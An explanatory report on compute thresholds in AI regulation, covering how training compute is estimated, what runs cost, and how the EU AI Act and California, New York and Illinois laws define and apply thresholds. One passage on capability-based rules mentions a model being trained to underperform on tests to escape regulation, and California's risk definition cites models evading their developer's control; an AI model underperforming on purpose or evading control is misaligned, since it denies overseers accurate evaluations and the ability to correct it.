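# How compute-based controls on AI training depend on who can train large models

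## Training compute and why rules are tied to it

Compute-based controls on AI are laws and proposals that apply to developers based on how much computation they use or could use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe that was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other rules require the owners of very large computing clusters to report them, or stop certain countries from buying the chips. Governments are worried about harm, such as a model helping an amateur make a pathogen, but nobody can test a model for that before it exists, so the rules use the quantity of computation as a proxy. It is a good proxy only as long as harmful models take a great deal of computation and few organisations can get that much unnoticed.

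### How developers make a large model

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with text to predict what comes next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Researchers call the remaining error the loss.

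Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model now writes whole answers or attempts whole tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026), describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. Inference means running the finished model to answer someone's question. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but popular services produce so many that inference takes up most of the world's AI computation, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

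Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images but are also good at doing vast numbers of simple multiplications at once. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers link thousands into a cluster that works on a single job. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) stresses this need for fast connections and notes that training has traditionally happened inside huge individual clusters. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon machine of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

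Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

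### Six operations per parameter per token

For a model of the standard design, the Transformer, two numbers are enough to estimate the compute of pretraining on the back of an envelope:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six by counting operations. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for the token. The software then works out how to improve the parameters by tracing the error backward through the model, layer by layer.

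The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer needs two separate calculations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth's surface, lists both. Calculating how the error depends on the layer's inputs takes 2 operations per parameter, and the preceding layer needs the result for its own calculation. Calculating how the error depends on the layer's parameters takes another 2. Adding the forward pass's 2 gives a total of 6 operations per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same count for its compute figures.

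Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the European threshold. Chips don't sustain their peak speed, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent of peak for pretraining. At 25 percent of peak, this run would take one H100 about 1,500 years, or 10,000 H100s eight weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips about fifteen months, or 100,000 chips a little under seven weeks.

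The formula is an approximation. It ignores the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which Kaplan and colleagues could neglect because their passages were short relative to the width of their models. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only those. RL needs a different count because the model must first write the answers it will learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass that writes the answers, two for another that compares them with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for learning. For plain pretraining, 6ND is usually close enough, and a developer can calculate it before renting any chips.

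### Why regulators picked compute

For lawmakers, the biggest attraction of training compute may be that developers can calculate it in advance. Testing what a model can do requires the model to exist, and by then someone can steal or copy it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes that developers must plan large training runs and allocate compute up front, so they know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Act therefore requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will.

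The timing of hardware controls matters because a model takes far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. Barnett adds that verifying the deletion of a trained model is an unsolved problem. A government that wants to control a dangerous model through hardware therefore has a few large sites to watch before the model exists and possibly an enormous number afterwards.

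Compute-based rules depend on a link between compute and ability. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as compute (C) rose, in proportion to C^−0.05 when the developer chose model size well. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Despite this modest gain, developers kept increasing compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Later research revised the curves but did not overturn the conclusion that more compute improves models.

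Loss is a weak guide to dangerous capabilities because it falls smoothly as compute grows, while particular skills can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, where small models scored close to zero and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but a regulator may not care if the all-or-nothing outcome is the one that does the damage. Nobody can tell from a FLOP count which dangerous skills a model will have, and supporters of thresholds mostly concede this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds to select models for notification and closer testing, then choosing safeguards based on the test results.

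Data, algorithms and talented people also make models better, so why not regulate those? Sastry and colleagues answer with four properties of compute.

- It is detectable. A large training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, fills an industrial building and uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. One estimate they cite puts the number of data centres above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023.
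- It is excludable. A chip is an object, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Nobody can recall a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. There is no comparable unit for a researcher's talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design.

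These four properties are not equally solid. Satellite images of a data centre show very little about what is running inside, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that most large data centres hold ordinary computers and that an owner could hide one underground. Detection therefore relies on what owners report. Counting chips is also different from counting the operations used to train one model, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for counting operations. Concentrated supply looks like the most solid of the four. Barnett, writing two years after Sastry and colleagues, still describes the chip supply chain as extremely concentrated, and considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

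### Four kinds of control

"Compute governance" includes at least four policies, though people often discuss it as if it were one. These policies impose quite different requirements on the people they cover.

The mildest type of control forbids nothing but places duties on developers whose models cross a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, they have to notify an authority, test the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked in a similar way, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it.

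The same executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report them, whether or not they had trained a model. They had to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough links between its machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, around 100,000 H100s, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the model rule, in under seven weeks.

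A ban on training runs above a set amount of compute would go much further, but so far it is only a proposal. In the version Barnett describes, states would enforce the ban by moving every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, tracking the production of new chips and restricting research that would let people do more with less compute. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it was complying.

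Restrictions on hardware sales don't require counting training runs. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to prohibit sales of the most relevant AI chips, and advanced equipment for making them, to Chinese organisations. Such rules target a country or a buyer, regardless of what the buyer intends to train or how large it will be.

### What a run costs

All four controls are easier to operate when few organisations can afford a large training run, and for a while few could. In March 2024, Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $104 million. The estimate assumed H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, a price of $2 per chip-hour, and an extra 50 percent for bugs and breakdowns. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100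 million on a single run but that many had spent more than $10 million, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating more developers than it had expected.

In spring 2025, the European Commission put the cost of training with 10^25 operations at "tens of millions of Euros", based on a 2024 estimate. In March 2026, Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit arithmetic, chips running at 15 to 35 percent of peak performance, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those assumptions give a cost of $12 million to $56 million for 10^25 operations and $120 million to $560 million for 10^26. The newer range is higher mainly because Denain and Wu assume a slower number format and less efficient use of the chips, so it is not evidence that training has become more expensive.

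Those prices cover one successful run by people who already know how to do it. Learning how costs far more. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. At OpenAI's ratio, a company that spends $100 million on a final run also spends more than $900 million on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that copies what works can presumably avoid some of that spending, but with only three companies in the sample, it is hard to say how much.

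When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. That may still be true of the very largest runs, but a fixed threshold does not rise as budgets grow. The analyst Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Clark's $104 million would have been about 24 percent of the 2023 total, while the top of the 2026 range, $560 million, is under 6 percent of what Anthropic spent in that single quarter.

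Forecasters expected a growing number of models to exceed the compute thresholds. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

### The two conditions

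According to Barnett, a training threshold is effective only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and the models that people can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

Either condition can fail without the other. The first fails if a developer can split a huge run across many small sites that nobody watches, even though the total compute is unchanged. The second fails if better methods let 10^24 FLOP do what used to take 10^26, even if inspectors see every large cluster. The first is then likely to fail too, because a smaller run fits on a smaller cluster.

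The second condition already looks doubtful at current numbers. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

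The harm from missing a model depends on the type of control. Barnett considers a ban, which can fail because of a single dangerous model trained undetected, since it may be impossible to recover every copy. If a reporting duty misses a model, the authority lacks a safety report it should have had, but it can lower the compute threshold or designate the developer by name. Export controls cannot prevent small training runs, but they delay a rival for as long as the models that matter need more chips than the rival can make, smuggle or rent.

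## Writing the rule: thresholds, duties and exemptions

A rule based on training compute needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what happens to developers who exceed it. A reporting duty that covers too many developers creates some extra paperwork, while a ban that covers too many stops useful research. Other choices get less attention but can matter as much: whether the rule applies automatically above the threshold or is only presumed to apply, whether small companies get lighter treatment, and how early developers can tell that the rule applies to them.

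### Picking the number

The first two compute thresholds fell on either side of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10^26, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts at roughly five times GPT-4's training compute. The lower threshold gives a regulator oversight of models that people already use, while the higher one applies only to a new generation that might bring new dangers.

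The executive order is no longer in force, but three states now use its general compute threshold. They did not adopt its separate rule for large computing clusters or its much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a size too small for a good chatbot. It is hard to apply because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, an outsider can't easily check how much of a model's training data was biological, and nobody has settled how much of a mixed dataset must be biological for the threshold to apply.

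At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. A ban has to be set well below the level at which models become dangerous, because models can be improved after training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. With a thirtyfold boost, a model trained with about 3 × 10^24 could be just as dangerous, so a ban at 10^26 would be far too high. But a limit as low as 10^24 would also affect many more developers. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a training run of that size costs roughly $1 million to $6 million, which many companies that nobody would call a frontier lab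 could afford.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Company-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Above $500 million revenue: published safety framework and risk summaries |
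| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Above $500 million: California's extra duties, plus registration with the state |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 10^26 | As in New York | Above $500 million: New York's extra duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
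| Agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 | Ban on the training run | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government on training plans and safety tests | None |

### What the developer then has to do

The American state laws address "catastrophic risk", but no state requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

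SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing it. According to the statute's full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Most companies would publish this information on a product page anyway. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

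A "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million, has further duties. It must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it applies safeguards, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. California does not set a level of safety that the framework must achieve. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it has little power over a developer whose framework promises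 very little.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this design by arguing that prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on somebody reading the disclosures and being able to tell whether they are true.

New York and Illinois go some way towards providing that oversight. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent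 third party every year to check their compliance, which no other state does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The version that the state's Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer to make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

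Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. That seems right for the definitions. The duties differ by state, and a developer that sells nationwide must meet the strictest ones, so from 2028 it will in practice be subject to the Illinois audit requirement.

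The EU imposes more substantive duties than California's SB 53. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, in addition to testing the model and reporting incidents. A company that describes its practices honestly can still violate these duties much more easily than it can violate SB 53.

### A presumption in Europe, a fixed definition in America

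In Europe, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the legal category of models with "high-impact capabilities". When it notifies the European Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

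The American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what it can do. A developer whose 2 × 10^26-operation run produced a mediocre model could argue in the EU that the model's limited capabilities should keep it out of the regulated category, but could not make that argument in California.

The fixed definition is easier to administer because it requires no adjudication, but it gives the state no way to regulate a model that is strong for its compute. This matters in practice because Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may well be a large frontier developer because of some other model, but SB 53 attaches its transparency reports, safety frameworks and mandatory incident reports to "frontier models", so a model below the threshold is exempt even when a covered company makes it. The statute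 encourages reports of incidents involving such models but does not require them. Its whistleblower protection is broader, allowing employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risk to raise concerns about any of a frontier developer's foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks), regardless of compute.

If many providers contest the presumption, the Commission has to judge capabilities case by case, which the compute threshold was supposed to postpone. The Commission can also designate models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so their developers can never be entirely sure they are outside the rule.

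### Company size and other exemptions

Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller companies by testing what the model cost or what the company earns. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the computation also cost more than $100 million. New York's original bill combined the same two thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

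The cost test raises the effective compute threshold as computation gets cheaper, without anyone voting to change it. At Denain and Wu's prices, every run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so at first the dollar figure changes nothing. Once such a run costs $90 million, the rule no longer covers it, although the model is no less capable than before. With a plain compute threshold, falling prices bring more developers under the rule because more of them can afford to reach it.

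All three states have settled on revenue instead. California's legislators started with a threshold of $100 million a year and raised it to $500 million after opposition from industry. New York then replaced its own compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026).

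Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford lawyers than of whether it can train a dangerous model. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product has almost no revenue, so it stays in the lighter tier however large its training runs. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in February keeps the lighter duties until the following January. Lawmakers did count the revenue of affiliates, so a technology giant cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

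Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties for breaching these duties apply only to large frontier developers. New York's penalty clause and the Illinois Senate's version have the same limit. A small developer that ignores the rules might still be liable under another law, and an employee could sue over retaliation.

Other exemptions are narrower. New York exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. New York and Illinois define a "person" as nongovernmental, so the rule doesn't cover government laboratories. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deploying it, which is sensible because a developer would otherwise have to publish its report before outsiders could test the model. California also excludes risks from information that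 is already public in much the same form.

None of the three exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that these models might warrant a lower threshold than others, because other people can train them further and nobody can recall them.

### When a developer has to know

Training compute can be calculated in advance, and a rule that applied only to finished models would waste that advantage. California therefore defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute. A company that begins a run planned for 2 × 10^26 FLOP is in scope from the first day, even if it stops after using a quarter of that compute.

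However, being in scope that early brings few duties. The transparency report is not due until release. During training, the developer must avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, respect whistleblower protections and report incidents. Unlike the EU's notification rule, SB 53 does not require it to tell the authorities that a large run is under way.

The Illinois Senate's version drops the words about intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using the specified computing power. It is less clear whether that covers someone halfway through a training run. Courts may never need to decide, since the same companies operate in California.

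Later training stages complicate the forecast. Suppose a developer plans a pretraining run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the American threshold, and months later decides to add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so this developer acquires duties it did not expect when it started. The European total is wider still and includes compute spent generating synthetic training data. (How the EU treats a company that modifies somebody else's model is a separate question, with its own rule.)

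### California's checklist

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consult interested parties, look at standards elsewhere, and consider how early and how easily a person can determine whether a definition applies and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. These last criteria are also useful for judging similar rules. They closely match those of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, which compared thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". The department took public comments on the definitions until June 1, 2026.

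**Early determination.** The European and Californian compute tests both do well on this criterion. California's revenue test does a little worse, because a company that starts training in October knows its current tier but may not know which tier it will be in when it releases the model in March. The European rules also have a weakness, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Its criteria include benchmark results and market reach, for example 10,000 registered business users, and nobody can know those before release.

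California's rule is clearly simpler than Europe's. Under it, a developer needs one compute total and one revenue figure, and the only vague term is "other material modifications". In Europe, a provider has to add up compute across every activity meant to improve the model, then decide whether to contest the presumption. A provider below the threshold has to consider a list of alternative criteria. The flexibility of the European rule is deliberate, and the expert group admired it.

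California does poorly on **verifiability by outsiders**, even though the state wrote that criterion. Training compute decides whether the law applies, but developers don't have to publish it. Revenue is easy to check for a listed company and harder for a private one. The registers in New York and Illinois will show which large developers acknowledge that they are covered, but not which ones should have filed and didn't. Europe does better because the Commission receives a notification, but this too starts from the developer's own count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, from which an auditor could independently work out the total, though SB 53 does not require the companies to hand over those records.

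### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds is strongest when they are used only to select models for further examination. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler call training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, so they leave the choice of safeguards to later tests.

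Much of the argument for compute thresholds rests on the problems with the obvious alternative, a rule that applies to models with dangerous capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several. Evaluators need a finished model and have no standard method, and two competent teams may reach different results, which is a serious problem if a small difference decides whether the law applies. It is much easier to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. A developer that wants to escape regulation could also train its model to do badly on the relevant test. It is much harder to cut training compute without making the model worse, at least with methods held constant.

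Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk, on which these thresholds rest, is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models beat much larger ones from a year or two before because data and training methods have improved. Hooker also argues that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict which skills will appear at which scale. Hooker found it striking that no model then in use met the executive order's 10^26 criterion, so the rule applied only to hypothetical future models and did not address present harms. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail.

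Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 about two months later. He warned of "a false sense of security" and wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones. In a well-known example, researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-design model, to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

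Supporters of thresholds can answer the MegaSyn example fairly easily. Heim and Koessler are writing about general-purpose models, and a law on those doesn't prevent another law on chemistry software. But some specialised models need a different kind of rule, not just a lower threshold, because they take so little compute to train that a threshold low enough to cover them would cover nearly every model.

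Hooker's objection that nobody can predict which skills will appear in a larger model is weaker than it looks when compute is used only as a filter. A filter selects models for examination, and unpredictable skills are a reason to examine larger models. The objection is much stronger against a rule that uses compute to set the safeguards directly, such as the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, which has no testing stage at which a harmless model above 10^24 FLOP could be exempted.

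The objection about small models catching up is harder to answer, and the evidence since 2024 has favoured Hooker. The usual reply, that a filter need not be accurate because tests come afterwards, holds for only one kind of mistake. Tests will clear a harmless model that the filter selects, after the developer has lost some time and money, but the rule triggers no tests for a dangerous model that the filter misses. The filter defence therefore works for a threshold low enough to miss very little, combined with duties light enough that developers can tolerate false alarms. Europe's 10^25 comes closer to that than the states' 10^26, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The states combined very light duties with a high threshold, but with duties as light as California's basic tier, they could have set a lower one.

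Hooker's essay recommends keeping compute as a measure, but with thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and consider other factors. The remaining dispute is over how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated and whether legislatures can keep up.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

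Each threshold in the table is a number of operations that stays the same until someone changes it. A relative threshold would depend on other developers' training runs. One version covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. If the largest run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. When someone completes a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 FLOP.

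This keeps the rule focused on the leading developers without new legislation. Kumar and Manning forecast that a tenfold margin would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, whereas the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. A relative threshold also limits how long each model stays under the rule. If the compute used in the largest runs doubled every six months, the pace Sastry and colleagues report for notable models, the record would rise tenfold in about 20 months, and the model that held the record at the start of that period would then be about to drop out.

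A developer can tell whether a fixed threshold applies to it by comparing its planned compute with the statute. Under a relative threshold, it also needs to know the size of the largest training run in the world, which the company that did the run may treat as a trade secret. Because the record can only rise, a developer that is safely below the threshold today will still be below it when training ends, unless the supposed record turns out to have been an overestimate. A developer just above the threshold, however, cannot know when its duties will lapse.

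A regulator could remove most of the guesswork by publishing a threshold every January and applying it to all runs that start that year. Developers could then plan around a fixed threshold that is still updated as the field changes. The regulator would need to know about the largest run, so this works better where developers must report their runs. California's yearly review looks like a step in that direction, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold itself, and whether it should raise it above 10^25 became a matter of dispute in 2026.

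The choice also depends on what the rule is for. If lawmakers fear surprises, they want to watch the newest and largest models, and a relative threshold keeps up with those. If they fear a model that helps someone make a pathogen, a relative threshold is a mistake, because the model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. SB 53 combines these aims. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by deaths and dollars, and uses a fixed threshold, yet it directs the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty, since it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

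## Counting a model's compute and finding who is above the threshold

A developer has to decide which operations to count before it can compare its training compute with a legal threshold. The counting is mostly bookkeeping for the developer, because its engineers know how large the model is, how much text it was trained on and how long the chips ran. Outsiders often know none of these things, so they estimate compute from remarks about cost or from the finished model's test results. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

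### Two ways to reach a total

The formula C = 6ND needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The other common method starts from the hardware:

C = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and peak speed is the number of operations per second the manufacturer quotes for the chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

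Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. The H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the second method gives

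(3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.39 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate from chip-hours is 16 percent higher than the 6ND figure, probably mostly because of breakdowns. The utilisation figure covers only the time the chips were training, but the chip-hours seem to include time they sat idle after faults. Meta reported that the chips were training effectively more than 90 percent of the time. Multiplying by 0.9 lowers the estimate to 3.95 × 10^25, with a range of 3.8 to 4.2 × 10^25 across the utilisation rates Meta reported. The 6ND figure should also be slightly higher, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens within a passage, which adds roughly 4 percent for a model of this shape reading passages of about 8,000 tokens.

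Epoch AI, which keeps a public list of models above 10^25 FLOP, estimates this model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and rates the estimate "high-precision". This is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one, so the choice of method makes no legal difference. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

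With either method, one mistake can cause much larger errors. An H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so someone who knows the chip-hours but guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. (The 6ND figure is the same in either format, and SB 53 doesn't distinguish between them.) With the parameter method, counting every parameter of a model that uses only one in eight for each token gives a total eight times too high.

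### What each law puts in the sum

California's SB 53 counts later training stages along with the original run, while the EU counts every activity meant to improve the model, including generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Neither law mentions failed runs. SB 53's phrase "original training run" suggests that an abandoned attempt doesn't count, but the EU's wording is more ambiguous.

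Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of which were generated by an older model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter of the older model. For RL, the example uses the figure of ten operations per parameter per token from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

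| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 12 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of example answers | 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| RL on 1.5 trillion tokens | 10 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Generating 3 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 3 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^25 |
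| An earlier pretraining run, abandoned a third of the way through | one third of 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 |

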